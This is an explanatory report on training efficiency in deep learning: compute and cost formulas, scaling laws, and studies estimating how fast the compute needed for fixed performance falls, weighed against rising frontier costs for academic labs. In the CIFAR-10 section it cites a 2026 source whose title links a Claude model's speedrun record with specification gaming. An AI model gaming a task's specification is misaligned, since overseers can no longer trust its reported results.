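# Training efficiency in deep learning and whether it lets academics catch up with frontier compute

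## What training efficiency is and what catching up would mean

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for these parameters and takes a lot of computation. Training efficiency is how well the trained network performs relative to the computation or money used to train it. It has improved quickly for more than a decade. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

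Meanwhile, the most capable models have become far more expensive to train. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training at the frontier (the ten most compute-intensive models at any date) has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Whether university researchers gain or lose ground depends on how fast the cost of achieving a fixed result falls compared with the rise in frontier costs, and on what "catching up" means.

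### Inside a training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) describes training as repeating these steps until the model reaches the desired quality or completes a preset number of rounds.

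The usual score is the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on data held out from training, so lower is better. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP. Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Training compute is the total FLOP used in one training run, excluding the experiments before it.

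A simple rule gives that total for most language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned that in the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

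C = 6ND

The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, which is a small share of the total in large models. In a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the rule in this form.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains such a model on 10 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The chapter *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* in *How to Scale Your Model*, a 2025 textbook by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes the same calculation for a Meta model with 70 billion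 parameters and about 15 trillion tokens. The result is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 850,000 times as much.

### From FLOP to dollars

Converting training compute into money takes three more numbers:

dollars = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's top speed according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. MaxText's *Performance metrics* defines it as the model's FLOP/s divided by the hardware's peak. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so large runs spread over many machines typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

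NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format usual for training. In mid-October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At 40% utilisation, one chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Training the small GPT-2 then takes a little over five chip-hours and costs about $14. Training the 70-billion-parameter Meta model takes 4.4 million chip-hours and costs $12 million. Willison's $20 run used eight A100s, an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, for 90 minutes, and the formula implies utilisation of about 55%. That is high, but the run used a single machine, so it lost no time to a network between machines.

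Each source of progress changes one part of the formula. Better algorithms lower the FLOP needed, and so does better data, because a model can reach the same loss on fewer tokens when the text is cleaner or closer to the task. Better software raises utilisation, and better chips raise peak FLOP/s. Competition or shortages change the price per chip-hour. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, a 2026 account of retraining the largest GPT-2, Karpathy credits newer chips, faster code, a better training algorithm and a better-filtered collection of web text. The gains multiply, so halving the FLOP needed and doubling the FLOP per dollar cuts the cost to a quarter.

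Because algorithms and data act on the same term, researchers usually cannot separate their effects by comparing finished models. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that most of what the field calls algorithmic progress may come from better data. In most studies, "algorithmic efficiency" covers both algorithms and data.

The terms in the formula are not fully independent. Bartoldson and colleagues rewrote the layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, so that it needed far fewer FLOP, but it ran more slowly because the new version moved more data through memory. Utilisation fell further than FLOP did. Reducing FLOP therefore may not save money, and someone has to time the run to find out.

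The price per chip-hour also depends on who owns the chips. For an owner, it is the value the hardware loses in that hour plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high. The barrier to ownership is the purchase price. They estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in depreciation and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. The formula also covers only the final training run. Experiments and failed attempts bring the total compute for developing a model to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and research staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of the four large models that Cottier and colleagues studied closely.

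### Scaling laws and the size of a gain

More compute lowers the loss in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and found that when they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, this relation is a straight line with a slope of −0.05. Such a relation is called a scaling law. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

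The line cannot stay straight for ever, since no model can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on a model called Chinchilla, fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments, and E is a floor that no amount of training removes. Only the part of the loss above E keeps shrinking as a power of model size and data, so on the plot the curve flattens as it nears the floor. The equation also shows how to spend a fixed budget: hold 6ND constant and choose the N and D that make L smallest.

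An improvement in algorithms or data shifts the whole line to the left, so that the same loss needs less compute. The usual measure of this shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's training compute must grow to match a newer one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) start with a model trained the old way with compute C, then apply the new method at the same C and record the better score. They estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed for that score, and the gain is C′/C. In the simpler version in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

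Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while a technique may help only with arithmetic. The gain can also vary with the amount of compute used, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function of compute, C.

Many studies instead report the speed of progress as a halving time, the number of months T in which the compute needed for a fixed performance level falls by half. A year contains 12/T halvings, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/T).

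| Halving time | Yearly factor | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 102 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |

The 16-month and 9-month figures come from studies of image recognition, and the 8-month figure comes from research on language models. Going from 9 months to 8, a change well inside the error of any such estimate, nearly doubles the efficiency gain over five years.

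### Three meanings of catching up

In the most modest sense, catching up means training a model today that is as good as one a leading company trained some years ago. A group can do this once the cost of reaching that level of performance falls below its budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. When Hernandez and Brown analysed efficiency trends for OpenAI in 2020, they repeated a call for more public funding of academic compute, so that universities could replicate and extend industry's work.

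The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability and another group being able to train a model that has it. Shortening it takes more than reproducing landmark results, because a university could reproduce one after another and still be four years late each time. If costs fall at a constant rate and the compute gap (the ratio of the company's compute to the university's) stays the same, so does the lag. It shrinks only if costs start to fall faster or the gap narrows. With frontier spending rising 2.4-fold a year, the gap widens for any group whose budget grows more slowly.

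Matching the current frontier means training a model as capable as the best one in existence. Falling costs alone do little to help academics do this, because companies benefit from them too. When everyone's algorithms improve, a developer with a hundred times the budget keeps that advantage and can use the savings to train something better. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and conclude that large investors keep their lead even as older capabilities spread, except where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since. A company that keeps its best algorithms to itself gains a larger lead than its budget alone would give it. If a company instead publishes a trained model's parameters, others can use the model even if they couldn't have trained it.

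As training costs fall, a university can therefore catch up in the first sense year after year without getting any closer to catching up in the other two.

### Who counts as academic

Academic compute budgets differ by a factor of several hundred. A single research group may have one machine with eight chips, or a grant to rent one. A university might have a cluster of a few hundred chips for all its departments. Researchers can also apply to use publicly funded supercomputers, which can have thousands of chips. The table uses round numbers for each, with H100s assumed to run at 40% utilisation and cost $2.74 an hour each.

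| Setting | Chips | FLOP in 30 days | Equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | 8 | 8 × 10²¹ | $16,000 |
| University cluster | 500 | 5 × 10²³ | $1 million |
| Public supercomputer | 5,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |

On these assumptions, training the 70-billion-parameter Meta model would take 63 years on the single group's machine, one year on the university cluster, and 37 days on the supercomputer if no other jobs were running on it.

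## Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012 to 2019

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto to recognise objects in photographs, and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It outperformed every earlier system and set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, so a university group with ordinary hardware was at the frontier in 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation would do that in 20 minutes for about 90 cents, though utilisation would probably be lower for such a small network.

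Eight years later, two OpenAI researchers used AlexNet for the first systematic measurement of how quickly training becomes more efficient.

### Retraining later networks to an old score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level their own copy of AlexNet reached. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. They then took later networks with public code, mostly standard examples from the programming library PyTorch, trained each from scratch on the same 1.28 million images, and counted the epochs (complete passes through the training images) it needed to match AlexNet. They calculated training compute by multiplying the epochs by the images per epoch and the FLOP per image. For EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient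 network in the comparison, they relied on figures from its developers.

Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, but they did change the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The usual schedule cut the rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks passed AlexNet's score at epoch 31, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, which often made the newer networks two to four times as efficient, but they left AlexNet on its original schedule. Some of the gain they measured therefore comes from a better schedule, which might have helped AlexNet too.

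### A 44-fold fall in compute

By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown gave this as a halving every 16 months. These are the networks that set the successive records:

| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | FLOP per epoch (AlexNet = 1) | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
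| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.51 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but reached the same accuracy in a tenth of the passes over the training data. ShuffleNet needed more passes than GoogLeNet, but each pass took far less compute. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, well-known designs from the years between AlexNet and ShuffleNet, needed more compute than AlexNet to match it, although their final scores were much better. The 44-fold figure is based on the most efficient network at each point, not the typical network of each year.

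Hernandez and Brown ran few controlled tests of what caused the gains, so their list of causes is partly judgement. It includes batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training; residual connections, which let information skip past a layer; and sparser layers, which do fewer multiplications. Shrinking ResNet-50, a larger network from 2015, to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy also made it 2.1 times as efficient.

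Another cause was architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. EfficientNet came partly from such a search, but the 44-fold figure counts only the compute for the final training run. OpenAI estimated that one earlier search, which trained 12,800 small networks, used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as training AlexNet. A university that reuses a published design gets the efficiency without running the search, but it would struggle to find the next design in the same way. Google developed GoogLeNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet, and the Chinese company Megvii developed ShuffleNet, so every record after AlexNet came from industry.

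The starting point is also slightly arbitrary. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold, or a halving about every 17 months. Other choices made the estimate too low. The copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, and nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach a low level of accuracy quickly. Hernandez and Brown thought the largest omission was the gain from AlexNet itself, because they did not count the compute that pre-2012 methods would have needed to match it, which might have been astronomical.

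For comparison, they used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, computation per dollar would have grown 11-fold over the seven years, though this is a reference figure and not a measurement of chip prices. Combined with the 44-fold gain from algorithms, that growth would cut the cost of training a network to AlexNet's level by a factor of about 480.

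### ResNet-50, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, to check whether the result depended on their original choice of accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of the 2019 record holder, needed 10 times less compute than ResNet-50 had about four years earlier. Hernandez and Brown reported that the compute needed halved every 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. That figure is approximate, since a tenfold fall over exactly four years would mean a halving every 14 months.

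Progress on other tasks looked much faster. In English-to-French translation, the 2014 system Seq2Seq used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2017 Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its full training run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The compute needed to match Seq2Seq therefore fell 61-fold in three years, halving every 6 months. The compute needed to match GNMT, a more recent translation system, fell 9-fold in one year.

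In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later, a halving every 4 months. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after two months, a halving every 25 days. In both games, single teams were improving their own systems, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing their results with the work of a whole research field. The original Dota program had trained for ten months while the game's makers kept changing the rules, which increased the compute used in that first run. Image recognition was the only task with a record long enough to show a trend.

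### A faster estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They collected the accuracy, estimated training compute and training-set size of more than a hundred published ImageNet models, then fitted an equation to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, too little of either compute or data can limit accuracy. Accuracy means top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess. AlexNet's is about 63%.

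Each year adds α_year to C, and doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2. Better algorithms therefore do as much as a doubling of compute in ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year years. With the fitted values, α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159, this comes to 0.67 years, or 8 months. Averaging over many resamples of the data gives 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The equation assumes a constant rate of progress, and the data were too limited to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

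Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their estimate was faster than 16 months. One was that AlexNet's score is an easy target. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer methods look less impressive, whereas no amount of compute may get them to a hard one. They calculated halving times for several targets:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
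| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The accuracy target affects the halving time greatly near the top of the range but only a little below 80%. Even at 60%, just under AlexNet's level, their halving time is less than half of 16 months, so the easy target cannot explain most of the difference.

Their other reason was that old networks run better on modern software, which hides some of the progress when researchers retrain them. But faster software shortens a run without changing how many operations it needs, so it should have little effect on a FLOP count. The better initial values in the copy of AlexNet are a more plausible example of the same problem. The two studies also cover different networks and years, and Erdil and Besiroglu left out models from architecture searches, the kind that set the 2019 record. Their interval includes 16 months, so the results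 do not contradict each other. Together, the studies support a halving time of around a year, with a wide margin of error.

Part of the difference may come from methods that help only when there is a lot of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Karpathy in which a tiny vision Transformer did badly on the compute budget of a 1989 network. A study of models at their published sizes can pick up the gains from such methods, while retraining to a low score may miss them. Research groups that can do only small runs would not get these gains either.

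### Training prices and later vision records

FLOP counts don't capture how chips, software and rental prices affect the cost of training. Stanford's DAWNBench competition recorded the dollar cost of reaching 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, almost exactly ResNet-50's level. According to DAWNBench's *ImageNet Training* table, the cheapest entry cost $1,113 in October 2017, $12.60 in September 2018 and $7.43 in March 2020, when the competition closed. Small teams could take part. In April 2018, a group from the teaching organisation fast.ai and its students trained a network in three hours for $72 on one rented eight-chip machine.

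A 150-fold fall in under three years is far more than algorithms alone can explain, given that the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years. The first entries left a lot of waste to remove because they used a larger network than they needed and ran for ten days or more on older chips. Most of the fall came in the first year. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) found that the cost of training an image classifier had dropped by only 63.6% since 2018, while InfoQ (2022) quotes the same report as finding a 223-fold drop since 2017.

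OpenAI planned to keep a public list of efficiency records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), but last updated it in June 2020. The best newer evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images, and it suggests slower progress. The time one A100 needs to reach 94% accuracy fell from about 10.4 seconds with a 2019 program to 3.29 seconds in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024). *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a time of 1.83 seconds in 2026, with a program that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 improved. The time therefore halved roughly every 2.8 years on the same chip. That rate includes software gains, and runs this short may be a poor guide to larger ones.

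### What cheaper image recognition did for universities

OpenAI based its advice to governments on the growth in compute use rather than on the efficiency trend. Its 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI recommended that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming so expensive. It repeated the call in 2020, this time asking specifically for academic compute. It added that academic institutions often made the advances that needed little compute, and that measuring efficiency would help to identify those advances.

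Old results become easier to replicate. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) trained 7,540 networks, each on half of ImageNet's categories, in about 30 minutes apiece on a single V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017. Training on the full data set could reach about 63% accuracy, the level of AlexNet's landmark 2012 result, in around an hour.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018, and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective compute as in 2012. They called this speculative, partly because the largest runs had moved from photographs to games. A university group that still had AlexNet's original amount of compute in 2018 would also have gained 25-fold from better algorithms, so the compute gap between it and the largest runs would still have grown 300,000-fold. If the group's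 hardware had improved at the rate of Moore's law, the gap would have grown about 37,000-fold.

Image recognition also moved away from small budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network. They accounted for only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a 2019 Google model, while compute accounted for half and extra data for the rest.

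In 2019, the same year EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet in four epochs, Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google set a record of 88.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. Their largest network took six days to train on a machine with 2,048 processor cores, and they drew on a collection of 300 million extra images. They released the trained models publicly.

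## Language models from 2012 to 2026: estimates from published results

Hernandez and Brown could afford to retrain old image networks, but large language models cost too much to retrain just to measure progress. Researchers instead estimate the trend from published results, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. For each model they need a score, a release date and the training compute, or the model and data sizes from which to calculate it. They then estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better algorithms and data. These effects are hard to separate because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms and data.

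### A scaling law with a time term

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and eight co-authors took this approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the information the analysis needed. The results were perplexity scores on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3, is equivalent to picking at random from 20 equally likely options for each token.

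The team started with the Chinchilla equation and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress. If β′ were 0.35, a model published two years later would learn as much from one token as the earlier model learned from two. The constants A and B differ between the test collections, but the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all. The team set the floor E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and this barely changed the result.

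Effective model size doubles every ln 2/α′ years, and effective data every ln 2/β′ years. Because training compute is 6ND, the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective model size and effective data, and T_C is the halving time of the compute needed to reach a given loss. If T_N were 12 months and T_D were 24 months, for example, T_C would be 8 months.

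The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team also tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall 7-fold if the halving time were 22 months and a billionfold if it were 2 months.

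Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms and data improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But the team found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in its data. It warned that the trend is not good evidence that a very small model using every modern technique could match a much larger one, partly because some techniques may help only in large training runs.

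Compute had also grown about a millionfold over those years. Using the same averaging method as the image-recognition study, the team attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and data sets, and 5–40% to algorithms. The switch to the Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

### One capability scale for many tests

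Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of what a model can do. Tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge are closer to what users want, but models often reach the top scores within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, as such tests are called in the field, and the equation was

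score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function from the image-recognition equation. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. The equation does not include dates or compute, so the scale does not assume any trend.

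The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. Within such a family, only compute can explain the difference in capability. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute added about 0.39 to capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

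Estimates of the yearly factor range from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. With a lower k, compute appears to add less capability, so algorithms and data must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed from the earlier families. They excluded distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, but developers do not always disclose which models are distilled.

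Ho and colleagues then checked the result more directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands, such as 0.8 to 1.1. In each band, they started with the first model whose compute they knew, added each later model that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through these models. The median across ten bands was a 10-fold reduction in compute per year, but individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. Each band contained only 6 to 12 models, and Ho and colleagues trusted this check less than their main estimate.

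### Matched models or a fitted equation

Drawing lines through matched models requires few assumptions. Each point is an actual model, so it shows how much compute was enough to reach a given level of performance at that date. But a line through three or four points can change greatly if one of them is unusual. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, the yearly improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, mentions another such line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year.

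The estimate also depends on the starting model. If the first developer to reach a level of performance used far more compute than necessary, the next efficient model makes progress across the field look fast. That saving is relevant to how quickly others can catch up with the first model, but not to how much the best methods have improved.

Fitting an equation to all the data reduces the influence of any one model, but the answer depends on the form of the equation. Because training compute and release dates rise together, an equation that attributes more of the improvement to compute may fit almost as well as one that attributes more to better methods. When Ho and colleagues fitted capability to compute and date in a single regression, their estimate was 20-fold a year instead of 6-fold. When they estimated k from all their models instead of from families, it was about 3-fold. A confidence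 interval calculated from one equation does not include this uncertainty. All these equations also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Both approaches can also undercount compute. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. A university can save compute this way only if someone has already trained the large model and made its outputs available.

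### Differences between developers

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have algorithms and data of the same quality at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this is plainly untrue. It would mean, for instance, that in 2025 Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI, or xAI better algorithms than academia.

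Differences between developers bias the estimate mainly when they are related to compute. They can be related because developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. Whitfill used the data term of the equation to show how this can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, their models improve for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to the amount of data. It then overestimates β, the benefit of extra data, and underestimates progress in algorithms. If developers with better methods instead use less data because they need less to stay ahead, the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress.

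Whitfill estimated the size of the effect using simulated models with the actual dates and data-set sizes from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year, but the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between quality and amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments, in which one team keeps its algorithms fixed and varies the amount of data, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, an improvement of 12% a year.

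Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the 2024 data differ in many other ways. The 2024 team attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. Still, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier work. The Rosetta Stone method partly avoids the problem because it estimates the benefit of compute within model families that use the same methods. But it relies on three families from one company, and its yearly trend still mixes developers of different quality.

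### Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3

Comparing GPT-3 with a later OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, provides a check on the slowest estimates of efficiency gains. The later model, a small one released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, compared with 32.4% for GPT-2 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score 25%.

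To turn this into a yearly rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with compute among GPT models that do not reason step by step before answering. It used that trend to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, then divided this by the compute gpt-oss-20b used to get the total gain, R. The two models are about five years apart, so the yearly factor is R^(1/5). Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32 and about 3,000 times in total.

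The wide range probably reflects how few GPT models there are to compare. The estimate also has errors in both directions. GPT-4 used better methods than GPT-3, so a line through both reaches high scores with less compute than GPT-3's methods would have needed, which makes the gain look too small. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, and leaving the extra compute this uses on every question out of the training total makes the gain look too large. Developers may also choose training data that suits tests like MMLU, which would make the gain larger on MMLU than on other tasks. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so it cannot distinguish the strongest models.

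Even so, an improvement of 12% a year would yield less than a 2-fold gain over five years, far below the 32-fold gain at the low end of this comparison. Whitfill's largest correction is hard to reconcile with what recent models can do on a fixed amount of training compute, though it may describe progress in predicting Wikipedia text.

### Post-training and the estimate of ten times a year

The halving time of eight months covers only pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which a language model learns to predict text. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers increasingly do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

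Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

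An estimate based only on loss would therefore find almost no progress between GPT-4o and o1, despite a substantial difference of 15.5 points. Epoch AI's own index is a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scale and gives o1 a similar score. On that index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

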